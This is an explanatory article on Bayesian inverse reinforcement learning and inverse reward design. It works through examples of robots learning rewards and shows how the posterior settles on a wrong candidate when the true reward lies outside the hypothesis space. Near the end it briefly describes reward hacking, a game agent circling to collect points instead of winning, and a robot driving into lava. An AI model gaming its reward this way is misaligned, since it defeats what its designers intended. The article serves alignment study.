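# Inverse reward design and Bayesian reward learning when the true reward is outside the hypothesis space

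## How a machine keeps a probability distribution over reward functions

Bayesian reward learning is a family of machine learning methods for learning what a person wants when nobody can write it down exactly. A reward function scores states, actions or whole courses of action by how desirable they are. Most training methods are given one reward function and look for behaviour that scores well on it. Bayesian methods start with a set of candidate reward functions, called the hypothesis space, and assign each a probability. They revise these probabilities as people demonstrate a task, correct the machine, give it orders or write instructions. The true reward is the function that expresses what the person wants, and the machine never observes it. The two best-known methods are Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which learns from demonstrations, and inverse reward design, which treats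 a designer's written reward function as evidence of what the designer meant.

Part of the interest comes from AI safety. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain about what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) presents Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning as one way to turn those principles into an algorithm.

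### A robot, a cup of coffee and a rug

Suppose a household robot carries coffee from the kitchen to a desk, across a floor divided into a grid of squares. The short route takes four steps, two of them on a pale rug. The long route follows the edge of the room, takes six steps and avoids the rug.

Researchers describe a task like this as a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (the square the robot stands on, whether the cup is full) and a set of actions (a step in one of four directions). A transition function gives the probability of each next state based only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The MDP also has a starting state, a reward function and a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each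 action, to every state, including states that a given trajectory never reaches, such as squares the robot lands on only if the dog knocks it off course.

A real house has far too many states for a designer to give each one its own reward. Designers usually choose a few features, measured quantities that they think matter, and make the reward a weighted sum of them. Abbeel and Ng (2004) made this assumption in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using driving as their example because it is hard to specify how a driver should trade one aim off against another. The coffee robot needs only two features, the number of steps taken and the number of rug squares crossed. Suppose each step has a weight of −1 and each rug square carries a penalty of w. If we ignore discounting because the trip is so short, the short way scores −4 − 2w and the long way scores −6. The short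 way is better if w is below 1.

### One behaviour, many rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward behind observed behaviour, given a description of the environment, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds a policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Their main difficulty was the size of this set, which always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is then equally good. They called this difficulty degeneracy, but it is now usually called partial identifiability, meaning that several candidate rewards explain the data equally well and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

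If someone never errs and always takes the long way round the rug, we learn only that w is at least 1. It could be 1.1 or 50. Mistakes help narrow the range if people make them more often when less is at stake, because the share of trips that go over the rug then indicates how much they mind crossing it.

Even so, some ambiguity about the reward remains. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that, under the standard model of a fallible demonstrator, two rewards produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by a combination of two changes. One is potential shaping, which adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracts it, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

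For an example of the latter, suppose the robot can carry the cup or leave it in the kitchen, and one trip in ten ends in a spill. Anna wants her coffee and hates stains, so she assigns 2 to a successful delivery and −8 to a spill. Ben only wants the cup out of the kitchen, so he assigns 1 to any trip, whether or not it ends in a spill. Carrying the cup has an expected reward of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1 for Anna and 1 for Ben, and leaving it is worth 0 to both. Their choices in this house therefore can't distinguish their reward functions.

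This does no harm as long as the robot stays in the house. Skalse and Abate show that rewards related in this way rank all policies identically in the environment where they were learned. But if the robot moves to a house with uneven floors, where half the trips end in a spill, carrying is worth −3 to Anna and still 1 to Ben. They also prove that no guarantee carries over if the discount factor changes or if the transition function differs, even in a single state. In the worst case, the learned reward is as far from the true one as their measure allows.

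Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that demonstrations of the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve ambiguity about the reward. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment for the next demonstration. Their method first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate, then picks the one that would add the most information where the estimate is weakest. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well.

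### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Early IRL methods dealt with the ambiguity by using a rule of thumb to pick one reward function from the set. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), instead put a probability distribution over the whole set. In their opening example, an agent repeats an action that returns it to the same state with probability 0.4 and sends it to two other states with probability 0.3 each. Any of the three states could be what makes the action attractive, and picking a single reward function would hide that uncertainty.

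Their method needs a prior, which is the probability assigned to each reward function before seeing any evidence. If the designer knows nothing about the rewards, the prior can treat all values within some bounds as equally likely. If most states probably don't matter, a prior concentrated around zero is more suitable. For treasure-hunting games in a dungeon, they used a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, and it performed markedly better than priors that ignored this link.

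It also needs a human model, the probability of each human choice given a reward function. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to collect reward, is not experimenting, and follows a fixed policy, so that each observed action counts as separate evidence. Write Q\*(s, a) for the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The model then sets

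P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open in that state. This is the Boltzmann-rational model. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows the best action takes nearly all of the probability. In between, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a reward function is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed choices given that reward function.

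The coffee robot starts with three candidates for w, each with a prior of one third, and β = 0.5. It updates this distribution after watching a person carry a cup the long way once.

| Candidate | w | Short way | Long way | Probability of long way | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 0 | −4 | −6 | 0.269 | 0.163 |
| Mild | 1 | −6 | −6 | 0.500 | 0.303 |
| Careful | 3 | −10 | −6 | 0.881 | 0.534 |

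The fifth column comes from the formula. For the careful candidate, it is exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−5)), or 0.881. Because the priors are equal and cancel, dividing each entry in that column by the column's total, 1.650, gives the posterior. A second long trip would raise the careful candidate's posterior probability to 0.71.

The result depends heavily on the assumed β. At β = 2, the same single trip leaves the hurried candidate with about 1 per cent of the probability, because a hurried person would then almost never go round. The mild candidate keeps 33 per cent. It gives the two routes equal probability whatever β is, so one long trip can raise the odds of the careful candidate over the mild one by at most a factor of two.

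### Walking through reward space

With three candidate reward functions, the posterior can be computed on a calculator. When the reward function has an unknown value for each of a thousand states, there are too many candidates to list, and the total needed to normalize their probabilities is impractical to compute. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, draws samples from the posterior instead. It is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk designed to spend time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

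The walk moves on a fine grid laid over the space of reward functions, where one point is a complete reward function. It starts at a random point, and the algorithm computes the optimal policy there. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Pick a neighbouring point at random.
2. Work out what every action would be worth under the new reward if the robot kept to the old policy. This only takes linear equations.
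3. If some action now beats the old policy's choice in some state, the old policy is no longer optimal. Solve the planning problem again, starting from the old policy, which usually needs only a few corrections.
4. Move to the new point with probability min(1, posterior at new point / posterior at old point). Otherwise stay put.

The hard-to-compute total cancels in the ratio. After enough rounds, the average of the visited points approximates the average reward under the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir proved that with a uniform prior and suitably scaled rewards, the number of rounds needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

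Ramachandran and Amir tested Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. It recovered rewards and policies closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. The simulated demonstrators were a learner stopped slightly short of the optimum and a planner with a limited horizon. Neither fits the Boltzmann formula exactly, so the method can tolerate some slight error in its model of the human.

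### Acting on a posterior

The simplest way to use a posterior is to average the candidate rewards and plan for that average. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this minimises the expected loss relative to the policy that is optimal for the true reward. Their proof uses the fact that, for a fixed policy, the total reward is a linear function of the rewards in the individual states, so the expected total equals the total under the expected reward. In the coffee example, the average of −4 − 2w is −4 minus twice the average of w, so only the average of w matters.

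Planning with the average reward ignores how uncertain the robot is. The average w after one demonstration is 1.9, and a robot certain that w = 1.9 would make the same plans as one unsure whether w is 0, 1 or 3. Suppose somebody turns the rug so that the short way crosses only one square of it. The short way now scores −5.9 on average and the long way −6, so the robot goes over the rug. Yet the posterior gives a probability of 0.53 to w = 3, under which that is the wrong choice. The theorem is right if the robot has to act now and only the expected reward counts, but the rug's owner may care about more than the expected reward.

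A risk-averse planner picks the plan with the highest worst-case score across the reward functions that remain plausible. With the turned rug, the short way could score as low as −7 and the long way scores −6 whatever w is, so the robot takes the long way. A milder version maximises the average score over the worst tenth of cases, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR).

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this caution on 100 random gridworlds of 8 × 8 squares. They scored policies on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best policy for the true reward gets 100. With an accurate posterior from MCMC sampling, the risk-averse plan raised the average over the worst tenth from 59.9 to 62.1 and lowered the overall average from 112.1 to 107.7. (Scores can exceed 100 because these two averages are taken over rewards drawn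 from the posterior.) On the true reward, the two plans scored about the same, at 75.8 and 75.4. Caution depends on the tails of the distribution, which approximations tend to get wrong. With the faster, approximate posterior that the paper introduces, the risk-averse plan lowered the overall average by about 17 points and improved the worst tenth by less than one point, well within the noise.

In the same experiment, however, the policy that is best for the true reward scored −4.1 on the worst-tenth measure, because it passes through squares that the demonstrations never covered. So a planner that avoids whatever it has no evidence about will also avoid some of what the person wants.

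### Asking for more

The robot can also use its uncertainty to choose what to ask. A question is informative only if the candidates disagree about what the person will do. If two routes are equally long and neither has a rug, the person picks one at random. That choice is as unpredictable as possible, but every value of w predicts the same 50/50 odds, so the robot learns nothing from it. Under one earlier query rule, the robot asks for demonstrations wherever the person's actions are hardest to predict. In the 2025 paper, Bajgar and colleagues built a gridworld with a "jail" square where all actions are equivalent. A robot using this rule asked about the jail every time and never learned anything useful.

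Their own rules maximise expected information gain, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. One version targets the reward itself, and the other targets mistakes in the robot's current policy. These can lead to different queries. If it is already certain that the long way is better, learning whether w is 3 or 5 reduces uncertainty about the reward but doesn't improve the policy. In the jail world, both versions found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 trials. A variant of the policy-centred rule, which weights each square by how often the robot visits it, was tested on a 10 × 10 grid with two possible starting squares. It reduced regret (the reward lost compared with the optimal policy for the true reward) to zero within 50 queries.

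The paper also gives the first proof for fallible demonstrators that such questioning ends with a reliable policy, meaning one whose regret stays under a chosen limit with a chosen probability. The guarantee is very loose. With 100 states, five actions, β = 4, a discount factor of 0.9 and tolerances of 0.1, the formula allows around nine trillion demonstrations. The proof shows that the process finishes, but only the experiments indicate how long it takes.

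### How large a task the methods can handle

Planning has always been the bottleneck, because finding the best behaviour under each new candidate reward means solving a whole reinforcement learning problem. Sampling methods remain practical mainly on small grids. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) worked on a grid of 100 states with a reward built from 16 features. Their program took 134 seconds for 500 sweeps over 20 short demonstrations.

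Their sampler also inferred how many kinds of people had produced the demonstrations. With two kinds, it sorted every demonstration correctly. With three, it found the right number of kinds but assigned many of the demonstrations to the wrong group. The grid contained no blue objects, so a person who liked blue and disliked red looked like someone who only avoided red, which is another, accidental case of partial identifiability. The sorting was no better on another grid with all the relevant colours, since people with different tastes still walked similar paths.

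In the 2026 paper, Bajgar and colleagues avoid the planning problem with a method called QVIRL, which keeps a distribution over the optimal values Q\* and calculates the rewards from it. Calculating an action's reward from Q\* takes one subtraction, its value minus the discounted value of the best action that can follow, while calculating Q\* from a reward takes much more computation. QVIRL also replaces sampling with variational inference, which fits a distribution of a convenient shape (here a Gaussian produced by a neural network) as closely as possible to the posterior.

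On the 8 × 8 grids, where MCMC sampling can supply the right answer for comparison, QVIRL's 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward of a state 90 per cent of the time. The intervals from an earlier variational method, AVRIL, contained it only 52 per cent of the time, which is severe overconfidence. QVIRL also ran on a simulated moon lander with an eight-number state and a highway driving task with a 25-number state. It was the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels, which it did on two Atari games, taking four 84 × 84 frames at a time. It scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, while the strongest non-Bayesian method in the comparison, which learns no distribution, scored 20.0 and 740.

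The good scores on Atari show that the policy works. They are weaker evidence about the uncertainty estimates, because nobody can sample the exact posterior of a pixel game for comparison. The researchers checked the intervals on gridworlds of 64 squares instead. They also set parts of the prior by hand, choosing for each game how strongly similarity in image patches, motion and overall layout should make two screens likely to have similar rewards. They gave the method the same value of β that had generated the demonstrations. When they tried wrong values on gridworlds, somewhat underestimating the demonstrator's rationality did less damage than overestimating it.

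### Which candidate, and whether any

The posterior represents the robot's uncertainty about which candidate reward function is right, which more demonstrations, or demonstrations in another house, can reduce. It does not measure uncertainty about whether any candidate is right, because its probabilities always add up to one over the candidates. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior probability by a likelihood, so a reward function that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero.

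In Ramachandran and Amir's experiments, the true reward was unlikely to fall outside the hypothesis space, because each state had its own free reward value and the space included almost any reward over those states. The true reward can more easily fall outside the space when rewards are built from features. Villin and colleagues explicitly state the usual assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already knows.

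Suppose the person in the coffee example avoids the short way because it passes a room where a baby sleeps, and does not mind the rug. Neither of the robot's two features relates to noise. After ten trips the long way, the careful candidate holds more than 99 per cent of the probability because it predicts those trips better than the other two. If the rug is then taken away for cleaning, all three candidates score the short way at −4 and the long way at −6. The robot therefore takes the short way, past the baby's room, whether it plans for the average or the worst case. If it asks questions only where the candidates disagree, it will not ask one here, since they agree.

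## What the posterior settles on when the true reward is missing

When the true reward is missing, a robot typically becomes confident in a wrong candidate, as the coffee robot did in the sleeping baby example. In the 1960s statisticians began to work out what Bayesian learning does when none of the hypotheses is true, and their results show which wrong candidate the posterior settles on.

### When the truth is on the list

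Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that Bayesian learning finds the truth under very general conditions. The version of his theorem in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) assumes that the observations are independent draws from the distribution that the true candidate predicts, and that no two candidates predict the same distribution. There is then a set of candidates with total prior probability 1 for which learning is consistent, meaning that if the truth is in that set, the posterior probability of any neighbourhood around it, however small, tends to 1 as observations accumulate. Reward functions never quite meet the second assumption because they are only partially identifiable, so at best the posterior closes in on a group of rewards that all produce the same behaviour.

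The theorem guarantees success only on a set with prior probability 1, which is its weak point. If the prior puts all its probability on one reward function, the theorem still applies, but it guarantees success only if that function is the true one. Miller accepts this criticism but thinks it misses the point, because when a prior spreads its probability over every value of a finite number of parameters, the exceptions take up no volume. We still can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular reward function is an exception, which *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) describes as the theorem's major drawback. A later theorem by Schwartz (1965), which *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) compares with Doob's, requires the prior to give some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. For a short list of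 candidates like the coffee robot's, these conditions reduce to the true reward having a prior probability above zero.

### The closest wrong candidate

If the truth has no prior probability, the posterior goes to the candidate whose predictions are closest to the real data, where closeness means Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Write P₀(x) for the real probability of an observation x and P(x) for the probability that a candidate gives it. The divergence of the candidate from the real distribution is

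D(P₀ ‖ P) = Σ P₀(x) log( P₀(x) / P(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible observations. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the candidate predicts the data perfectly and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the candidate rules out something that actually happens. Through the human model, each candidate reward has a divergence from the person's real behaviour.

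Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior becomes confined to a set of candidates that he called the asymptotic carrier. This set may contain more than one candidate, and the posterior need not converge within it. In 1970 Berk gave conditions under which the posterior does converge to a single point. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the theory to infinite-dimensional hypothesis spaces and derived how fast the posterior converges to the candidate with the smallest divergence. One can think of that candidate as the projection of the truth onto the hypothesis space, and a similar projection result holds for rewards in language model training.

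For a finite list of candidates the proof is short. Take two of them, A and B. After n independent observations,

posterior odds of A over B = prior odds × exp(n × average of log( P_A(x) / P_B(x) )).

By the law of large numbers, the average log-likelihood ratio of A to B tends to its expected value under the real distribution. That value is D(P₀ ‖ P_B) − D(P₀ ‖ P_A), because the terms in P₀ cancel. If A is closer to the real distribution than B, the odds in its favour therefore grow exponentially, even if A is itself far from that distribution.

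With infinitely many candidates there are two more things to control. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, first show that the candidates near the best one together keep enough of the likelihood, which is why the prior must give them some probability. The other danger is that, although each distant candidate is very likely to fit badly, one out of a huge number may fit well by luck. They rule this out by assuming that a statistical test can separate all the distant candidates from the data at once. The main conditions of the 2006 theorem are:

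- The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- Some candidate attains the smallest divergence, and that divergence is finite.
- The prior gives enough probability to candidates close to that one.
- The hypothesis space is not too complex, in the sense that a limited number of convex sets can cover the candidates at any given distance from the best one, with the data able to reject each set.

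Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the prior condition holds and the posterior still fails to concentrate. They also make a first attempt to handle observations that are independent but come from different distributions.

In reward learning, the first condition holds if situations are drawn at random and the person responds to each in the same way every time, because each pair of situation and choice is then an independent draw. A robot that picks its own questions breaks this condition, since the answers it has already received influence which situations come next. So does a person who changes their behaviour because of what the robot did last time.

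The conditions can also fail in ordinary-looking problems. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) generated data for which the right answer was a flat line. Half the points, chosen by coin toss, lay exactly on the line, and the rest scattered around it. The candidates were polynomials of degree up to 50, all of which assumed the same amount of scatter everywhere. The flat line was the candidate closest to the truth and had substantial prior probability, but the posterior favoured complicated curves. In a version with up to 50 input variables, the squared error over the first 100 observations was about three times that of the best candidate. The posterior eventually recovered, but this took much longer when there were 100 variables to choose from.

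This happens because an average over several bad candidates can predict better than the best single one, so the posterior can keep its weight spread over them. It can only happen if the hypothesis space is not convex, meaning that a blend of two candidates' predictions may match no candidate. Boltzmann models of choice are usually not convex either. Grünwald and van Ommen chose their data to produce the problem and leave open how common it is in practice.

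### A body and a laptop

In the next example the theorem works exactly as it should, and the robot still learns something false.

A robot carries things past a woman sitting at a table with a laptop. She wants it to keep away from her body and doesn't care about the laptop. She repeatedly chooses between two paths that differ by one unit in distance from her body and one unit in distance from the laptop. Her true reward has a weight of 2 on distance from her body and 0 on distance from the laptop, and β = 1. The path farther from her body is also farther from the laptop in 80 per cent of the choices, and nearer to the laptop in the other 20 per cent. These numbers are made up, but researchers have met the same confusion between features in data from a real robot arm.

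The robot represents only the laptop. It considers laptop weights of −1, 0 and +1 and gives them equal prior probability. One of these is the true laptop weight, but none gives the true reward, which also depends on her body.

She takes the path farther from her body with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 0.881. She therefore takes the path farther from the laptop with probability 0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.119 = 0.728. The table compares this with the candidates' predictions. A candidate's log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the choice she made.

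| Laptop weight | Predicted probability of the path farther from the laptop | Average log-likelihood per choice | Nats behind +1 per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | −1.042 | 0.457 |
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.693 | 0.108 |
| +1 | 0.731 | −0.585 | 0 |

A lead of 0.108 nats per choice adds up to 10.8 nats after 100 choices, or odds of about 50,000 to 1 for the candidate that gives weight to the laptop over the one with the correct laptop weight. After 1,000 choices the odds are around 10⁴⁷ to 1, so more data of this kind only makes the robot more certain of the wrong laptop weight.

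The answer also depends on where the laptop is. If we swap the 80 and the 20, so that the laptop is usually on the other side, she chooses the path farther from it only 27.2 per cent of the time. The weight −1 now wins by the same margin, and the robot concludes that she wants it close to the laptop, even though her preferences haven't changed. The correct weight of 0 wins only if the path farther from the laptop is also the one farther from her body in between about 34 and 66 per cent of the choices. A designer can arrange this by moving the laptop around, but would know to do so only if they already suspected that her body matters.

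The harm done by the wrong weight depends on the situations the robot faces next. As long as the mix of situations stays the same, a robot that follows +1 passes farther from her body 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under the correct laptop weight, which would leave it choosing at random. If the laptop then moves to the other side of the table, the robot passes closer to her body 80 per cent of the time.

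The candidate that fits best can lead to the worst choices even if the situations never change. Suppose that in the 20 per cent of choices where the distances disagree, the paths differ by five units in their distance from her body, so the better path is worth 10 to her instead of 2. She now almost always takes the path farther from her body in those cases. Candidate +1 is still the best fit, 0.085 nats per choice ahead of 0. A robot that follows it gains 2 in 80 per cent of the choices and nothing in the rest, an average of 1.6. Tossing a coin would gain 1.8, and following −1, the candidate with the worst fit, would gain 2.0. The likelihood measures how well a candidate predicts her choices, not how much she loses when the robot takes the wrong path.

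Grünwald and van Ommen note that for some tasks, the candidate with the smallest divergence is also the best one to use. In linear regression, for instance, it has the smallest squared error. For tasks where this is not guaranteed, they say that one has to redesign the model or at least adapt it to the task. Choosing actions with a reward that lacks an important feature is one such task.

### When two candidates are equally wrong

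The table example also illustrates Berk's warning that the posterior may never settle. Suppose the two distances agree in exactly half the choices, and the robot's list contains only −1 and +1. She now takes the path farther from the laptop half the time, so both candidates are equally far from the truth. Each choice moves the log odds up or down by exactly 1 nat, with equal probability. After 100 choices, there is a 37 per cent chance that the odds favour one candidate by at least 22,000 to 1. Which candidate they favour is random, and more choices can reverse it.

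Grünwald and van Ommen use a similar example in which the real coin is fair, but one candidate lands heads 20 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. They also show that the posterior is slow to separate candidates that fit almost equally well. If the real coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the 80 per cent candidate is better, but there is still about a 10 per cent chance that the 20 per cent candidate is ahead after 50 tosses. If the real coin landed heads 80 per cent of the time, that chance would be about 2 in 100,000.

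Even when one hypothesis clearly fits best, the width of the posterior can be misleading. In the 2012 paper, Kleijn and van der Vaart consider a model that assumes measurements have a variance of 1 when the real variance is different. The posterior centres on the right mean, but its width reflects the assumed variance. If the real standard deviation is 3, a 95 per cent interval contains the mean only about 49 per cent of the time. If the real variance is below 1, the interval is wider than it needs to be.

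### Learning more slowly

One remedy is to give the data less weight. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior. Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian learning, and η = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with a method called SafeBayes. For each value of η, it goes through the data in order and predicts each observation using a candidate drawn at random from the tempered posterior so far. It then picks the η with the smallest total loss. Using one candidate per prediction removes the advantage of blending bad ones. In the flat-line problem, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. When the model was correct, it did about as well as ordinary Bayesian learning.

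In the laptop example, tempering only delays the result. With η = 0.1, the odds for +1 over 0 after 100 choices are about 3 to 1 instead of 50,000 to 1, but they reach 50,000 to 1 after 1,000 choices. Tempering multiplies every log-likelihood by the same number, so it never changes which candidate is ahead. The delay may still be useful if it gives people time to notice a problem. SafeBayes is unlikely to provide it here, because it picks a low learning rate when the posterior fails to concentrate, and the untempered posterior puts 99 per cent of its probability on +1 after about 40 choices. This is close to what Grünwald and van Ommen call benign misspecification, so that label tells us little about safety.

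McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, proved that once there is a moderate amount of data and the posterior has concentrated, the choice of the tempering parameter η makes almost no difference to the predictions, whether or not the model is correct. Tempering can help with small samples, but it can't fix poor calibration caused by a misspecified model.

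In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) propose a more radical change to what the posterior is for. They argue that more of the same unexplained data should not make anyone more certain. Physicists, for example, don't become surer of the Standard Model by repeatedly measuring a muon magnetic moment that it fails to predict. Ordinary Bayesian learning scores each candidate separately and averages the scores. Their method scores the averaged prediction instead, so the posterior stays spread over candidates that explain different parts of the data, no matter how much data arrives. But there is no simple rule for updating this posterior with one new observation, and standard sampling algorithms cannot compute it (*Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, 2026).

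This would fix the tie at the table. If the only candidates are −1 and +1 and the person takes each path half the time, such a posterior would settle at half the weight on each instead of swinging between them. It would change almost nothing in the original example, where she takes the path farther from the laptop 72.8 per cent of the time. Candidate +1 predicts 73.1 per cent, so the best blend has about 99 per cent of its weight on +1.

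### Checking the predictions

A posterior predictive check draws a candidate from the posterior, uses it to simulate new data and compares the simulation with the real data. If some feature of the real data is rare in the simulations, something is wrong with the model. Grünwald and van Ommen consider these checks crucial to Bayesian practice, because a large mismatch requires a new model, not just more updating.

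Whether the model passes a check against the woman's choices depends on which feature one compares. In a typical run of 100 choices, she takes the path farther from the laptop 72 times, and a robot convinced of +1 expects 73, so the model passes on this feature. The long-run rates, 72.8 and 73.1 per cent, are so close that detecting the difference would take more than 100,000 choices.

Now suppose somebody separates the choices by whether her body and the laptop were on the same side. In the 20 choices where they were not, she takes the path farther from the laptop about twice, while candidate +1 predicts 14 to 15 times. The gap is more than six standard deviations, so the model fails badly. This check requires a record of where her body was and a person who thinks to use it. It shows only that the candidates are wrong, so someone still has to identify the missing feature and add it.

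A richer hypothesis space can make this kind of check useless. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses the maximum-entropy model, a close relative of the Boltzmann model, and considers any behaviour in which every action has a nonzero probability. If rewards can take any value, setting each action's reward to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it reproduces this behaviour exactly. If the person doesn't decide in the way the model assumes, that reward may not be theirs, but comparing its predictions with their behaviour in the same environment won't reveal the error. Predictive checks can therefore detect a wrong hypothesis space only when it is too narrow to fit the data.

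Zafar and Nicholls suggested using a predictive check to choose the learning rate, taking the smallest η at which the check no longer rejects the model. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, analysed this rule for linear models with normally distributed noise and an uninformative prior. If the amount of noise is known, the result of the check is the same for every η. If it is unknown, the result depends on the number of observations, the number of inputs and η, but not on the data. The rule then usually picks the smallest η considered. In Le's simulations, intervals meant to cover 90 per cent of new observations covered 97 to 99 per cent and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from choosing η on held-out data. The exact result applies only to this class of models, but it shows that a predictive check can fail to test the model against the data.

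### None of the above

The robot could also reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis that stands for every reward not on its list. Bayes' rule needs a likelihood to update this hypothesis, so the designer has to decide how likely each choice is when none of the listed rewards is right, and the posterior depends on that decision.

Suppose the catch-all has a prior of 1 per cent and the three laptop weights share the rest equally. Suppose first that the catch-all treats every possible frequency of choosing the path farther from the laptop as equally likely. After 100 choices, 72 of them for that path, the catch-all's probability has fallen to about a third of 1 per cent, because candidate +1 already fits the overall frequency, while the catch-all spreads its probability over frequencies that did not occur.

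Now the catch-all has two unknown frequencies, one for choices where her body and the laptop are on the same side and one for the rest. In the same run, she takes the path farther from the laptop in 70 of the 80 same-side choices and 2 of the other 20. The odds now favor the catch-all over +1 by about three million to one, despite its small prior. As with the predictive check, this works only because the designer has told the robot to record where her body is.

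Even when the catch-all has the highest posterior probability, it gives the robot no reward to plan for, because it describes how often she takes each path but not what she wants. The designer has to decide separately whether the robot should then stop, ask her, or copy what she did before.

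## The robot that meets lava: inverse reward design

Inverse reward design applies Bayes' rule to a reward function that a designer has written, whereas other methods apply it to a demonstration. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduces the method with the example of an engineer, Alice, and her mobile robot, Rob. Alice wants Rob to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She trains a perception system on the terrain she expects and builds a reward function on its output. Rob is then used in a place with lava. Because the perception system was not trained on lava, it gives the lava a meaningless label, which results in an arbitrary reward, and Rob may drive into it.

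Alice's reward function worked in every setting she had in mind, but it failed because of something she left out. The paper calls this kind of failure a negative side effect. It also covers reward hacking, where a robot scores well without doing the job. In its example, a boat in a racing video game circled on the spot collecting points instead of winning the race.

### Reward design and its inverse

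The method starts from the designer's side. A reward design problem, as Singh and colleagues formulated it in 2010, has four parts:

- a true reward r\*, which the designer has in mind but can't write down exactly;
- a world model M̃, which is an MDP without a reward, where she expects the robot to act;
- a set R̃ of proxy rewards that she could write;
- an agent model π(ξ | r̃, M̃), the probability that the robot follows trajectory ξ if she gives it the proxy r̃.

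The designer has to pick a proxy that makes the robot's trajectories in M̃ score well under r\*. In the inverse problem, the robot is given the world model, the possible proxies, the agent model, the proxy she picked, and a prior over a hypothesis space R of possible true rewards. It must infer a posterior over R.

Singh and colleagues studied robots that plan badly, because such robots can do better when their reward differs from the designer's goal. Inverse reward design instead assumes that the designer has limited abilities.

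In practice, the world model M̃ can stand for a test environment or for a designer's mental picture of where the robot will work. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell described a company that builds a warehouse full of mock living rooms and has engineers adjust the reward until a household robot tidies all of them properly. The warehouse is M̃ in this case, and the company can record what was in it. If M̃ is the designer's mental picture, somebody has to guess what it contained.

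### A proxy is as likely as its behaviour is good

The central assumption is that the more true reward a proxy's resulting behaviour earns in the training environment, the more likely a designer is to write that proxy. The assumption does not cover how the proxy performs in other environments.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with how people understand each other. If someone says that some of the apples are red, we infer that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Rob likewise interprets what Alice wrote by considering what else she could have written.

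To turn the assumption into a formula, let the reward of a trajectory be a weighted sum of its features, wᵀφ(ξ), where φ(ξ) holds the feature totals along the trajectory. Alice's proxy has weights w̃ and the true reward has weights w\*. Write φ̃ for the average feature totals that the robot would produce in training under her proxy. The human model is then

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w\*ᵀφ̃).

This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, with β now measuring Alice's skill at writing rewards. Bayes' rule gives

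P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z̃(w),

where Z̃(w) adds up exp(β wᵀφ) over the behaviour φ that each possible proxy would have produced. If we left it out, a candidate that hands out large rewards for everything would always win. Dividing by Z̃(w) means that a candidate gains only if Alice's proxy does well under it compared with the other proxies she could have written.

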